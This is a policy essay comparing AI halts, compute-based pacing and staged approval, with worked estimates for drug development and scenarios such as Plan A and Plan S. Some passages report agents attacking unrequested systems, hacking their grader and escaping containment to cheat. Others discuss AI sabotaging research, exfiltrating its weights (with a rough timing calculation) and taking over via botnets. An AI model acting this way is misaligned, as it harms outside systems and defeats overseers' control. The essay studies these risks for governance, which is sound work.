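The proof covers only the predictor, not the misuse of an honest system or the agents that people build on top of one. According to the 2025 paper, building such an agent might take little more than a program that repeatedly queries Scientist AI about what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer, and includes the result in the next query. The combination would have a goal, a memory and a way to act, although the predictor has none of these. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

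A predictor can also influence the world without help. If people trust it and it forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the forecast true. A forecast that the bank will survive may also come true. The system then has two accurate answers to choose between, and its choice affects what happens. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking it what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and using a second copy to check whether releasing the answer would do harm. They accept that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

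Convenience is probably the strongest pressure towards agency. If a task has 1,000 steps and a person takes five minutes to approve each one, approval alone takes 83 hours, or about two working weeks. A company that let the AI approve its own steps would finish much sooner. The time saved matters a lot in software, where each step may take seconds, but much less in biology, where an experiment may take three weeks. So autonomy saves the least time in some of the work people most want from AI, such as finding cures, and it saves a great deal in AI research, which a halt would restrict anyway.

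Some existing systems are already on the wrong side of Aguirre's line, or close to it. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio mentions agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. Halting AI at its present level would therefore not create a world of only tools. Governments would also have to restrict how companies use the agents they already have.

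### What existing AI can do

The best recent evidence for large benefits from existing AI comes from medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for physicians.

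Looking things up helped a lot on its own. Physicians working without references got only 22% of the hard cases right, according to Park (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24.

The physicians were generalists, and hospitals usually give such hard cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the simulation didn't show whether patients would do better, though a planned hospital study may help answer that. But the gap between the system and the physicians is wide, and billions of people can't easily see a specialist. If the results hold up in hospitals, a halt that kept this system running could still bring much better medical care than most people have now.

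Existing AI also has potential that people haven't yet used. In a 2026 study that MIT Sloan described, the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. One way to read this is that writing code is only part of the work. If it takes up a share f of the effort behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, output rises by a factor of

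1/(1 − f + f/2.8).

This equals 1.3 when f is about 36%. The 180% is an upper figure, so the result is rough. On these numbers, even an AI that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only about 56%. Companies would gain more from reorganising how they test software and decide what to build, and they could do much of that during a halt.

Small specialised models can sometimes beat large general ones too. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI had generated from their own papers. Leading general models predicted the ratings poorly. A fairly small model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. This supports Aguirre's view that narrow training can replace some general intelligence, at least where people can supply thousands of examples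 of good judgement.

### What stronger models add

Microsoft's result is also evidence that halting general AI progress would limit medical benefits, because the system depends on that progress. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that the system did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's general-purpose models.

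Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation were enough for 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". Webb may be right about growth, but if AI development had stopped with those models, the world wouldn't have had the later ones that made Microsoft's system so accurate. A halt today could rule out similar improvements in the future.

Developers increasingly get scientific results from general agents. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition (2026) notes that some people dislike calling AI the discoverer, because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing range of tools. Human scientists with good tools might have made the same discovery, but they would have had to coordinate a lot of work that the agents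 did themselves.

This is one reason to share Carlsmith's view that the trade-offs will be harsher than Aguirre hopes. Hard problems often cross several fields and take many steps, so generality and autonomy are useful for the same reasons they are dangerous. Carlsmith still thinks safer kinds of AI could in principle provide many of the same benefits, but he warns supporters of restraint not to play down what people might lose.

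Amodei expects far more from powerful AI. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He was imagining millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working on their own for days or weeks at a time. Aguirre's reply to visions like this is that medicine doesn't need "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses", because millions of human scientists could use better tools.

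Amodei's AI might not count as superintelligence in Carlsmith's sense. It resembles the table's example of victory by avoiding the problem, in which large numbers of fast agents are only somewhat smarter than people. But it would have all three properties that Aguirre wants to keep apart. A halt that allowed AI up to this level could keep most of the medical benefits Amodei describes, but people would also have to keep millions of capable agents under control.

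### A new drug

Drug development shows where more intelligence would help. In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated how long each step typically takes after researchers choose a target, such as a protein that contributes to a disease.

| Step | Typical time | How existing AI helps | What more capable AI might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a molecule that acts on the target, and improve it | 4.5 years | Predicts protein shapes and proposes molecules | Better molecules for difficult targets |
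| Test it in cells and animals | 1 year | Flags some toxic molecules early | Fewer failures |
| Test it in people, in three phases | 6.5 years | Helps to recruit patients and analyse data | Better targets and more effective drugs |
| Submit it to regulators and launch it | 1.5 years | Drafts and checks documents | Little |

These steps add up to 13.5 years. If AI reduced the first step from 4.5 years to 1.5, the total would fall to 10.5 years. If AI found the perfect molecule instantly, the total would still be 9 years.

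A drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, followed roughly this pattern. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule, and said it took about 18 months to reach a candidate, which it announced in early 2021. In June 2025 it published encouraging results from a trial in 71 patients, but the drug still needed larger trials. Testing took most of the time, even though AI did much of the early work.

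Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explains how medicine differs from mathematics. A computer can check many mathematical answers at almost no cost, so an AI can try huge numbers of them and quickly learn which work. AI has improved the best known results on problems open for decades this way. In medicine, each test is slow and expensive, and gives only part of the answer.

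Most drugs also fail. On the Lilly figures, only about 12% of those that enter human trials reach the market, so a company has to test eight or nine to get one. The second phase, which tests whether the drug works in patients, has the lowest success rate, at 34%. Doubling that rate would halve the number of drugs a company has to test for each one that reaches the market. That would require understanding the disease better and choosing better targets, where more capable AI might help most.

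By 2024, existing AI hadn't clearly made new drugs more likely to work. Jayatunga and colleagues found that year that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase one clinical trials, which mainly test safety, well above the industry's usual rate. About 40% passed phase two, which tests whether a drug works. That was close to the usual rate, though the sample was small. AI seemed to be producing better molecules but not yet finding better targets.

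More capable AI could shorten the trials indirectly. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients to detect any benefit. A standard rule of thumb for the number of patients in each group of a trial is

n ≈ 16/d²,

where d is the size of the drug's effect compared with the natural variation between patients. If d is 0.2, each group needs about 400 patients. If d is 0.4, it needs about 100. A drug that works twice as well therefore needs only a quarter as many people to show it.

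Safety testing is harder to speed up. To be 95% confident that a side effect affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, doctors have to treat about 3,000 people without seeing it, however good the drug is. Some harms also take years to appear, and proving that a treatment slows ageing may take decades. AI might find an early sign in the blood that predicts the later result, but researchers would need long-term records to confirm that it does.

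Money and urgency can speed up parts of drug development that intelligence can't. Moderna and American government scientists designed a covid-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and the US regulator authorised it that December. The trials went quickly because governments paid in advance, companies overlapped steps that normally follow one another, and many people were catching the disease. Governments could do some of this for other drugs during a halt.

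### A matter of degree

Nobody knows how much faster medicine would advance with tool-like AI. The table shows the effect of different speeds on a treatment that would arrive in 60 years at the present rate of research. The last row uses a tenfold speed-up, which is what Amodei's prediction amounts to.

| Speed of medical research | Treatment arrives in | Share of Amodei's time saving | Progress made in the next ten years |
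|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 60 years | 0% | 10 years' worth |
| 1.3 times | 46 years | 26% | 13 years' worth |
| 2 times | 30 years | 56% | 20 years' worth |
| 3 times | 20 years | 74% | 30 years' worth |
| 10 times | 6 years | 100% | 100 years' worth |

Tools that doubled the speed of research would save more than half the time that Amodei's AI would save, so young people would keep much of the benefit. Someone with ten years to live would lose a great deal, because they would see 20 years' worth of progress instead of 100.

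If tools affected medicine as much as AI has affected software releases, people would get only about a quarter of the time saving. So a halt might cause anything from a moderate delay to the loss of most of the gain, depending on how well the tools work and how willing people are to change hospitals, trials and regulations. The loss would also be larger for any benefit that people can't reach without superintelligence.

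Aguirre argues that if some benefits do need superintelligence, people can wait until it is safe, and almost everyone will still enjoy them. This is roughly true if the wait is short. About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year wait would exclude some 600 million people, or 7% of those now alive, and a 50-year wait would exclude a large share.

Better tools also make a longer wait for superintelligence reasonable, since fewer people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic case, the best delay is 9.4 years. If tool-like AI cut the yearly death rate by a third from the start, the best delay would rise to 12.7 years.

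Tool-like AI could provide some of the transition benefits too. Aguirre would use AI to rewrite important software so that attackers can't break into it, and to help rival groups reach agreements. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help researchers find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and how to build one. Researchers could trust it more than an agent with its own aims, which might give them code with a hidden flaw. Existing models are also useful to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because AI was too weak then to teach researchers much about alignment, whereas current models offer "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

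Bengio and colleagues say that a predictor supervising an agent must be at least as capable as the agent, so a modest tool couldn't supervise a superintelligence. A predictor that could would probably also be able to answer most of the scientific questions people want a superintelligence to answer. Building a safe one would be close to victory. But it could also answer questions about how to train more powerful AI, so its owners would have to stop people from using it to break the halt.

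A strict halt might stop anyone from building this predictor. Scientist AI is a new way of training general-purpose AI, and Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer and more accurate with more computing power. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban that kind of research and limit computing power. Unless members made an exception, the rules that prevented dangerous agents would also block one of the more promising ways to get AI's benefits without them.

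## Halts, slowdowns and staged approval compared

Whether a halt should make an exception for research like Bengio's depends on whether the halt is meant to be permanent. People who intend to live without superintelligence for good can refuse every exception that might help someone build it, but people who intend to build it once they know how must allow the research they need to learn how. Even if the two policies began with the same rules, their prospects could be very different by the twentieth year.

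### What the time is for

The simplest use of the time gained by a halt is to let alignment researchers continue their work. They would need existing models to experiment on and enough compute to train altered versions, so the halt would have to permit some training. The halt could also let more people take part. According to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, only a small fraction of the people with the right skills can work with the latest models in 2026, because the rest are outside the leading companies.

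Nobody knows how long this research would take. Suppose it consists of W researcher-years of work that people can share out, plus s years of steps that have to happen one after another, such as waiting for one experiment before designing the next. With n researchers it takes

T = s + W/n years.

If s is 3 years and W is 10,000 researcher-years (both numbers are invented), 500 researchers need 23 years and 5,000 need 5 years. AI that did the work of a million researchers would need just over 3 years.

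This is why many people want AI to do the research. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow, and he sees work on real AI systems, including work by AI itself, as the key goal of restraint. Amodei's hope that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger makes most sense if AI does much of the work. But the halt would then have to permit large numbers of capable research agents, perhaps better than today's. The same agents could improve AI's capabilities, and a misaligned agent might produce flawed safety research that looks sound.

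Yudkowsky and Soares don't trust AI to do this work, and doubt that people as they are now could do it either. They would use a halt to make people more intelligent. Such a halt could ban nearly all AI development, but many countries would have to relax their laws on altering embryos. It would also have to last a long time. If scientists needed ten years to develop a safe method for embryos, and the children needed 25 to become researchers, the research would begin after 35 years. Gene therapy for adults might be quicker, but nobody has shown that it can raise intelligence. Carlsmith points out that even enhanced researchers may eventually have to experiment on real AI systems, and somebody would then have to decide which experiments to allow.

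Governments could also use the time to build institutions, such as inspectorates and rules for sharing benefits. This requires no new AI, so they could do it even during the strictest halt. The IAEA was founded less than four years after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't take effect until 1970. Better institutions would help limit frontier capabilities, but they wouldn't by themselves make a superintelligence safe to build.

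The longer the work takes, the more the durability of the halt matters. If a halt has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 17% chance of lasting 35. If the yearly chance of collapse is 1%, it has a 90% chance of lasting ten years and a 70% chance of lasting 35. So a plan that relies on enhanced children needs a far more stable agreement than one that relies on AI researchers.

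### Approving one step at a time

Carlsmith calls stopping all further progress "red-lighting" and approving a further step "greenlighting". He thinks people may go wrong by imagining a single pause, during which researchers solve the problem and after which the race resumes as before. He would rather keep the restraint in place at every level of capability, with a realistic way to earn permission for the next one. In outline, such a scheme would work like this:

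1. The regulator sets a ceiling on capability and says what evidence would justify raising it.
2. A developer that wants to go higher describes the training run it plans, predicts what the model will be able to do, and writes a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe enough.
3. Independent assessors look for mistakes in the argument and run their own tests on the developer's existing models.
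4. If they approve, the developer trains the model, tests it along the way, and stops if it turns out to be more capable than predicted.
5. The assessors examine the finished model before anyone relies on it, and above all before anyone uses it for AI research.
6. Researchers learn what they can from the new model, and the regulator considers whether to raise the ceiling again.

The required standard can change over time. Carlsmith suggests that it might have to if unapproved projects are catching up. Suppose that an approved superintelligence would have a chance p of ending in catastrophe, that a reckless project's would have a higher chance P, and that the reckless project has a chance u of finishing first in any given year. Leaving other dangers aside, waiting another year is worthwhile only if

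the yearly fall in p > u × (P − p), approximately.

If p is 10%, P is 50% and u is 5%, safety research has to reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points a year to justify waiting. If better enforcement cuts u to 0.5%, a reduction of 0.2 points a year is enough. Regulators with weak enforcement may therefore have to approve systems they would refuse if they had more time.

Within one country, staged approval resembles the regulation of aircraft or nuclear power. Carlsmith would make it illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards. He thinks the safety cases should be at least as detailed as those for commercial flight. The assessors would learn companies' trade secrets, but a court could punish them for leaking those secrets.

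### What a safety case gives away

Between rival countries, no court can do that. To judge whether a new model will be safe, assessors may have to know how the developer trains it, what design it uses and whether people can still follow its reasoning. People running a hidden project would most want the same information. A halt avoids this difficulty because inspectors only have to find the chips and check that nobody is using them for forbidden work, which they can do without seeing any algorithms.

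Carlsmith expects it to be difficult, though perhaps not impossible, to evaluate and approve AI jointly without sharing algorithms. Sharing them gives away little if companies' security is so bad that rivals steal them anyway, but if security is good, it could be very hard to persuade governments to accept sharing.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares three ways of running joint approval and a shutdown. Under "total research transparency", almost all code, experiments and results are public, but model weights are kept secure. Under "filtered transparency", researchers and auditors work inside a secure site and outsiders see only approved reports. Under "algorithmic security", nobody inside the research site may leave or send messages out. The table gives the plan's very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak, and what each guess implies for a hidden project.

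| Regime | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | Time for a project with 1% of the compute to match today's frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 6.6 years |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 9.4 years |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 32 years |
| Shutdown | None, because large-scale research stops | Depends on the project's own research |

The last column applies the earlier catch-up formula. It assumes that approved research halves the required compute every eight months, and that the hidden project benefits only from the share that leaks. The project would catch up sooner if it also did its own research, and later if regulators slowed the approved research.

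Algorithmic security looks best in the table, but people can memorise an algorithm, so the site would have to hold its researchers almost like prisoners. Outsiders would also have to trust the few auditors inside. The plan recommends total transparency, despite the leaks, on the grounds that bad regulation is a bigger worry than hidden projects. If everything is public, academics and rival companies can look for errors in a safety case, and governments don't have to rely on experts whose employers want approval. Companies also have less reason to race for better algorithms if their competitors see every discovery at once.

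Ajeya Cotra, who recently led a long effort to inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI at the leading companies, supports the idea in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Under total transparency, roughly speaking, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher sees and run any experiment a researcher can run.

The danger of transparency is that nobody can take back a published discovery. If researchers found a method for training powerful AI on a few hundred chips, transparency would make it available to every government and criminal group that could obtain the chips. The plan mainly guards against this by discouraging new algorithms and letting most progress come from larger training runs, which inspectors can see.

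### Plan A

The fullest proposal for staged approval between rivals is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen and five colleagues published in July 2026. In the scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040; it would have arrived in 2030 if they had done nothing. The policy it describes, called Plan A, treats restraint as temporary. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

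The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't a co-author, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s, alarming advances convince the American government that it has lost control of events, and the president proposes a joint regime to China. China agrees because it shares some of those fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

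The two countries then take control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records and power use. They move the existing chips into data centres that both sides can audit. The scenario estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but Alexander thinks engineers could have it ready in one or two years.

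In the early 2030s the two governments jointly raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, and companies everywhere may use the resulting models. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Millions to billions of copies then work on alignment, medicine and most other problems.

Since these AIs may not be trustworthy, the plan relies mainly on containing them. AIs from other companies and countries watch what they do, and guards search people who enter or leave. Limits on outgoing data are meant to stop an AI from copying itself out. Alexander writes that this would take decades, but the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* allows about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each could copy itself out in about 23 days if it had the whole connection to itself. Containment therefore depends on the people and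 programs that watch the connection as well as on its speed.

Around 2040 in the story, once researchers are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give the AIs control over a few critical matters, such as nuclear weapons, to prevent wars and coups. People still make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, although Alexander says the AIs should wait until 2100 if they need that long to be sure it is safe.

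*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a slowdown that is expected to feel extremely fast. In its scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year in the mid-2030s, and only 8% of Americans have paid work. A "citizen's dividend" rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Alexander hopes for a cure for cancer by 2035.

If these forecasts were even partly right, Plan A would give up few of the benefits that people alive today care about, and would reach something close to victory before anyone built a superintelligence. But rapid growth would strain the agreement. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years. The scenario deals with this by confining AI-driven growth to special zones that all the members monitor, which requires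 far more supervision than counting chips.

The scenario also assumes that American leaders make only good decisions while everyone else acts in their own interest, so it argues that a good outcome is possible, not that one is likely. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job, and governments have to decide whether to ban it. The commentary *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan offers no procedure for settling such disputes, short of the countries destroying each other's data centres. They would soon need a procedure if they disagreed about a valuable technology.

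Other critics object that the plan would let an elite decide what research the world may do. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the Project answers that regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous research and the evidence behind each decision would be public. Publishing the evidence would make bad decisions easier to spot, but it wouldn't give anyone outside the two governments the power to reverse them.

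### Plan S and the danger of collapse

The Project calls a shutdown Plan S and bases it on the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. Companies could run existing models but not do large-scale research or train new ones. The scenario includes about six months of Plan S in 2029, before the joint regime starts.

| | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| New training | Allowed under a rising ceiling | Banned above a low limit |
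| AI available for safety research | Up to the level of the best human experts | About the present level |
| What rivals must reveal | Almost all AI research | Where their chips are and how they use them |
| Main benefits during the wait | Very large, if the forecasts are right | Those of existing AI |
| Way out | Built into the plan | Left for members to agree later |

The main argument against Plan S is that it will break before anyone has found a way out. Alexander notes that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades but had all expired by 2026. If an AI treaty fails after decades of little progress, the race resumes, perhaps among more hostile governments. *We're Not Ready* warned earlier that ending a partial halt could bring much faster progress than if nobody had paused, because chips and methods would have kept improving during it.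 Plan A therefore proposes using the agreement while it lasts.

But Plan A could collapse too, and its members would then have much better AI and many more chips than the members of Plan S would. The Project calls this "dry tinder" and proposes a remedy, "mutually assured compute destruction". In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its new ones in Mongolia, within easy reach of the other side's forces. If the deal ends, each owner is supposed to destroy its chips rather than let its rival seize them. But a government might hesitate to destroy the machines that run its economy, and its rival would have to be sure that it wouldn't hesitate.

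Some supporters of a shutdown reply that governments could destroy most AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines inside those factories, and could disperse the engineers who know how to rebuild them. Rebuilding the chips and factories alone might take the decade or more that Scher and colleagues estimated. If governments also destroyed the knowledge and tools needed to make the machines, the delay might be several decades. If the treaty then collapsed, countries would begin a slow rebuilding effort that others could see, rather than a race within weeks.

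This is a strong reply to the claim that a halt can't outlast its treaty, but it makes hidden chips more important. Suppose a country has hidden 1.5% of the world's chips. If the others destroy 90% of the rest, the hidden share grows to about 13%. If they destroy 99%, it grows to about 60%, and that country has more compute than everyone else combined. Its chips would wear out, and it couldn't buy new ones, so the danger would be greatest in the first several years. Governments could reduce the danger by finding the hidden chips before destroying their own.

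Dismantling the industry would also make a deliberate restart harder. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that even an ordinary pause would probably scare off investors, who would be difficult to win back. Katja Grace, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), thinks people who stopped AI would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time, since they would hardly forget about something so valuable. Grace's argument is more convincing for a halt that leaves the factories standing. After a complete dismantling, a government would have to spend enormous sums for a decade before it saw any benefit, and leaders often put off such projects.

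The choice between the plans depends on how stable the agreement would be and how much help more capable AI would be with safety research. Plan S is better if a treaty could last for generations and more capable AI would be too dangerous to learn from. Plan A is better if the treaty might fail within ten or fifteen years and AI at the level of human experts could safely do most of the research. The Project leans towards Plan A but isn't certain.

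### Pacing in practice

Both plans need a treaty that doesn't exist, so most current proposals are less ambitious. The employees' open letter of July 2026 called for an international effort to pace AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered ways to do this in the US alone.

A rule could require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Safety research is hard to define because the same experiment can improve both safety and capability. The publication requirement is meant to address this, since a company gains little from disguising capability research as safety work if its competitors can read the results. Another option is to allow AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months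 earlier.

The Project's ideal in July was a limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Independent assessors would estimate the risk, and a company that found a safer way to work could move faster. But if three companies each ran a separate 1% risk every month, the total risk would reach 42% in 18 months. If the slowdown stretched this period to 30 months, the same limit would allow 60%. A monthly limit therefore has to tighten as the period lengthens, or a slowdown could allow more total risk.

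By December the Project preferred limits on compute, at least for now. Auditors can measure compute, but risk has to be estimated. Companies could pressure the people who estimate it, and a hostile government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Governments or companies could then cap the share that goes to capability research. IFP has also proposed moving resources from capability research towards use and safety.

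In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company initially uses 64% of its compute for capability research. In the model of software progress that Tadepalli used, cutting this to 15% would roughly halve the speed of progress if research labour stayed the same. If AI did nearly all the research and had to run on the same chips, progress would slow to about a quarter of its original speed. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of rapid AI self-improvement, by about a year. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to negotiate something like Plan A or Plan S.

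Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can take extra compute for safety from customers or from capability research. Only taking it from research delays new capabilities and so gives safety work more time. In the main simulation, moving customers' compute to safety early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

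Those results suggest that companies could reduce risk a good deal without slowing down. But Gan's regulator limits how long any capability can be delayed, so the model doesn't test a pause of many years. It also assumes that more compute reliably produces useful safety knowledge. If alignment needs ideas that take years to develop, reallocating compute would help much less.

### Amodei's essays

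Amodei proposed a form of pacing in September 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, that democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an agreement with China while keeping its chip export controls. Anthropic committed to the evaluators straight away.

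In November Amodei turned these ideas into principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and outside bodies would test the models. The government could block a release or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He also wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without any person understanding what is happening.

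His main tool for this is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. The company could still sell access to it, so customers might get new models before the company's own researchers could use them. The wait would give people time to study the model before it could influence its successor, and would give the model less opportunity to sabotage AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

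### Why the modelled delays are short

Lifland published the Project's estimates of how much the training delay and the waiting periods would slow AI. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the training delay estimate is for dangerous capabilities in general. The table's last row adds Larsen and Dean's rough estimate of how much a cap on compute would slow the intelligence explosion.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
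|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days (dangerous capabilities) | Not estimated separately |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research | About a year (intelligence explosion) | Not estimated separately |

Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run delays dangerous capabilities by only about 5% to 7% of that time. Its researchers kept working, and they can use the wait to test better methods and prepare better data, so the run may produce a stronger model when it starts. Competitors lose no time. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the delay, but even a delay three times as long would be little more than a week.

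A 14-day waiting period has a larger effect than a six-week training delay because it applies repeatedly. The estimates assume that companies observe the waiting period throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland generously assumes that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

A simple calculation shows why even 60 to 90 days doesn't achieve more. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that progress at any moment depends on how capable the research models are. Without a waiting period, capability grows at a continuous rate a. If companies have to use models that are w years old, the growth rate falls to r, where

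r = a × e^(−rw).

If capability doubles once a year, a 75-day wait slows growth by about 12%, and a year's progress takes 13.6 months. If it doubles four times a year, a year's progress takes nearly 18 months. The rule therefore slows AI most when AI is improving fastest, which is when people most need the time. But it never stops progress, because researchers can always use last season's model, and the rule doesn't slow the work people contribute to the research.

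All these estimates come from a group that favours much stronger measures, and its model depends on its own guesses about how AI research works. The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. A cap that removes most research compute should slow research more than a rule about which model researchers may use, and either should slow it more than postponing a single run.

Small measures may still be useful as practice. A company that has obeyed a 14-day wait knows how to check compliance and where the loopholes are. Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's safety measures to compete for staff and customers, which he calls a "race to the top". If every leading company adopted a 90-day wait, the effect would be much greater than if Anthropic acted alone.

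### Pace or pause?

Amodei opposes a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes people can build AI safely. He says the chance of disaster isn't fixed, as it is in a roll of the dice, because careful training, monitoring and safeguards change the odds, and "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He also expects well-built AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

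In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate for what is coming. He adds that a company near the front pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy.

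Lifland supports Amodei's risk assessments, testing and evaluators, but wants to pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with help from AI. The Project estimates that Chinese companies would catch up about a year after an American halt, so the United States can't gain enough time by halting alone. A pause would show China that the Americans were serious and give the two governments time to negotiate.

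Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is therefore a strong argument against a long American pause, but a much weaker one against a short pause to seek a deal, or against a deal that binds both sides. The Project argues that a short pause might even protect the American lead, because companies' security is currently too weak to keep out foreign governments. If the companies race ahead, China may steal their best models soon after they are built.

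A pause could also begin with a single company. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading developer stop its capability research, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others don't follow. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. It would lose some of its lead if nobody joined, but it would have tested whether the others were willing to stop.

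Lifland would also have the United States resume AI development if negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. American companies would then develop AI as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the US government tried to slow China down. That fallback is close to what Amodei recommends now, so their immediate disagreement is about whether to halt development while seeking a deal.
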